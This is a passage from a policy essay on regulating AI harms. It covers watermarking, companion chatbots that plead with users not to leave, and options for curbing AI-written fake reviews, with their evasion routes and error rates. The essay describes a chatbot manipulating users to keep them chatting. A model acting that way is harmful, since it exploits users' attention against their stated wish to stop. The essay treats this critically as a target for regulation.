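The bigger difficulty is that some people want the harmful version. Refrigerator owners did not need the chlorine in CFC-12, but someone who fakes a photograph of a politician needs people to believe it is real, so a marked picture is a poor substitute. People who want to deceive will look for tools that don't add marks, though honest users will accept them. Text is a particular problem because rewording it can remove a mark. The law requires marks to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible.

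Features that encourage dependence may be better candidates. For example, a companion chatbot might plead with users to stay whenever they say goodbye. Its users would probably be just as happy with one that let them go. The company gains from the pleading, and if it alone stopped, it might lose business to competitors. A single deadline for all companies would reduce that risk, as the Protocol did for DuPont.

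A regulator could require companies to remove such a feature from new products after one year and from existing ones after two. It would first need evidence that the feature causes harm and that a better design keeps most of the benefit. The experiment with Turkish students, which compared two versions of a chatbot, is a good model for gathering that evidence.

But companies could redesign a feature more easily than chemists could invent a refrigerant. If the rule banned pleading with users to stay, the chatbot might instead promise to reveal a secret tomorrow. The Protocol dealt with close substitutes by listing obscure chemicals alongside the common ones, but nobody could list every way of keeping someone in a conversation. The rule might have to limit a result instead, such as how often people keep chatting after they say they want to stop. Companies would then have to give regulators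 access to their records or let them run tests.

### Fake reviews under each approach

Fake reviews show how the three kinds of list would differ. In the earlier example, a million reviews cost about $67 in compute and earned their seller $10,000.

| | List of services | Banned use | Product feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules cover | Card networks, banks and suppliers of hosted models | Businesses that buy or sell fake reviews | Review sites |
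| What regulators count | Review sellers' payment accounts | Reviews they can prove are fake | Share of reviews linked to a purchase |
| Likely evasion | False business categories, other ways to pay, open-weight models | Selling from abroad, hiding payments to reviewers | Sham purchases |

Under the first approach, an investigator could order a batch of reviews, find out which bank received the payment and have the account closed. This would reduce the seller's income, which is far larger than the cost of computing. Losing 1 per cent of sales would cost the seller $100, more than if the price of compute doubled. Suppliers of hosted models could also look for accounts that request thousands of reviews. Closing payment accounts would not stop a restaurant owner who writes fake reviews with an ordinary chatbot, because nobody pays for those reviews.

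A ban on fake reviews would cover the restaurant owner as well. The United States has had such a rule since October 2024. But a regulator has to show that the reviewer never ate there or that the restaurant paid for the praise, and the text of a review rarely proves either. Detecting AI-written text would not prove that a review is fake, since a real customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest one.

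A duty to mark AI-written text would not help much here. A seller could use a model that adds no mark, or write a rough fake review and have AI polish it, since the law exempts tools that assist with standard editing. Phasing out the publication of reviews without proof of purchase is more promising. Review sites could have until a fixed date to link each review to a purchase.

Each fake review would then require a purchase. If postage and fees came to $1 per purchase, a million reviews would cost $1 million instead of $67. A business charging one cent per review would collapse, however cheap AI became and whichever model wrote the text. Fakes would probably become more valuable as they became rarer, so some sellers of expensive products might still pay for them, but the price would have to rise a hundredfold to cover the purchases.

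### Costs and mistakes

Controls on services give private companies a lot of power. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* notes that automatically refusing payments to known spammers would raise civil liberties concerns, although similar restrictions already apply to some online gambling. A business that loses card payments may not survive long enough to appeal. Broad categories can also hurt honest sellers. McCoy and colleagues report that in 2011 Visa classed all online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that took on new ones to have at least $100 million in capital.

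Even an accurate filter can block many genuine reviews. Suppose a site receives 10 million reviews, of which 5 per cent are fake, and its filter catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine ones. It blocks 450,000 fake reviews and 190,000 genuine ones, so about 30 per cent of the reviews it blocks are genuine. Requiring proof of purchase could instead exclude customers who paid cash, or patients who do not want a review site to know which clinic they visited.

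Companies may also have to read private messages to find the harmful ones. In October 2025, Denmark's agency asked the phone company Telenor to explain how it filtered text messages to prevent fraud, including how it stored them and which staff could see their contents (*Afslutning af tilsyn vedr. filtrering af SMS-beskeder*, 2026). Suppliers of hosted models would face similar questions about people's conversations, which can be much more personal than text messages.

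People who run open-weight models on their own computers avoid both this kind of monitoring and the controls. The EU's new law partly accounts for this. When users get around a model's safeguards, the corrections the law expects from the supplier depend in part on how the supplier released the model, including whether it was open-source. Controls on payments, advertising and review sites still work if people running their own models need to sell or publish the results, but not if a company runs an open model on its own machines to replace its staff.
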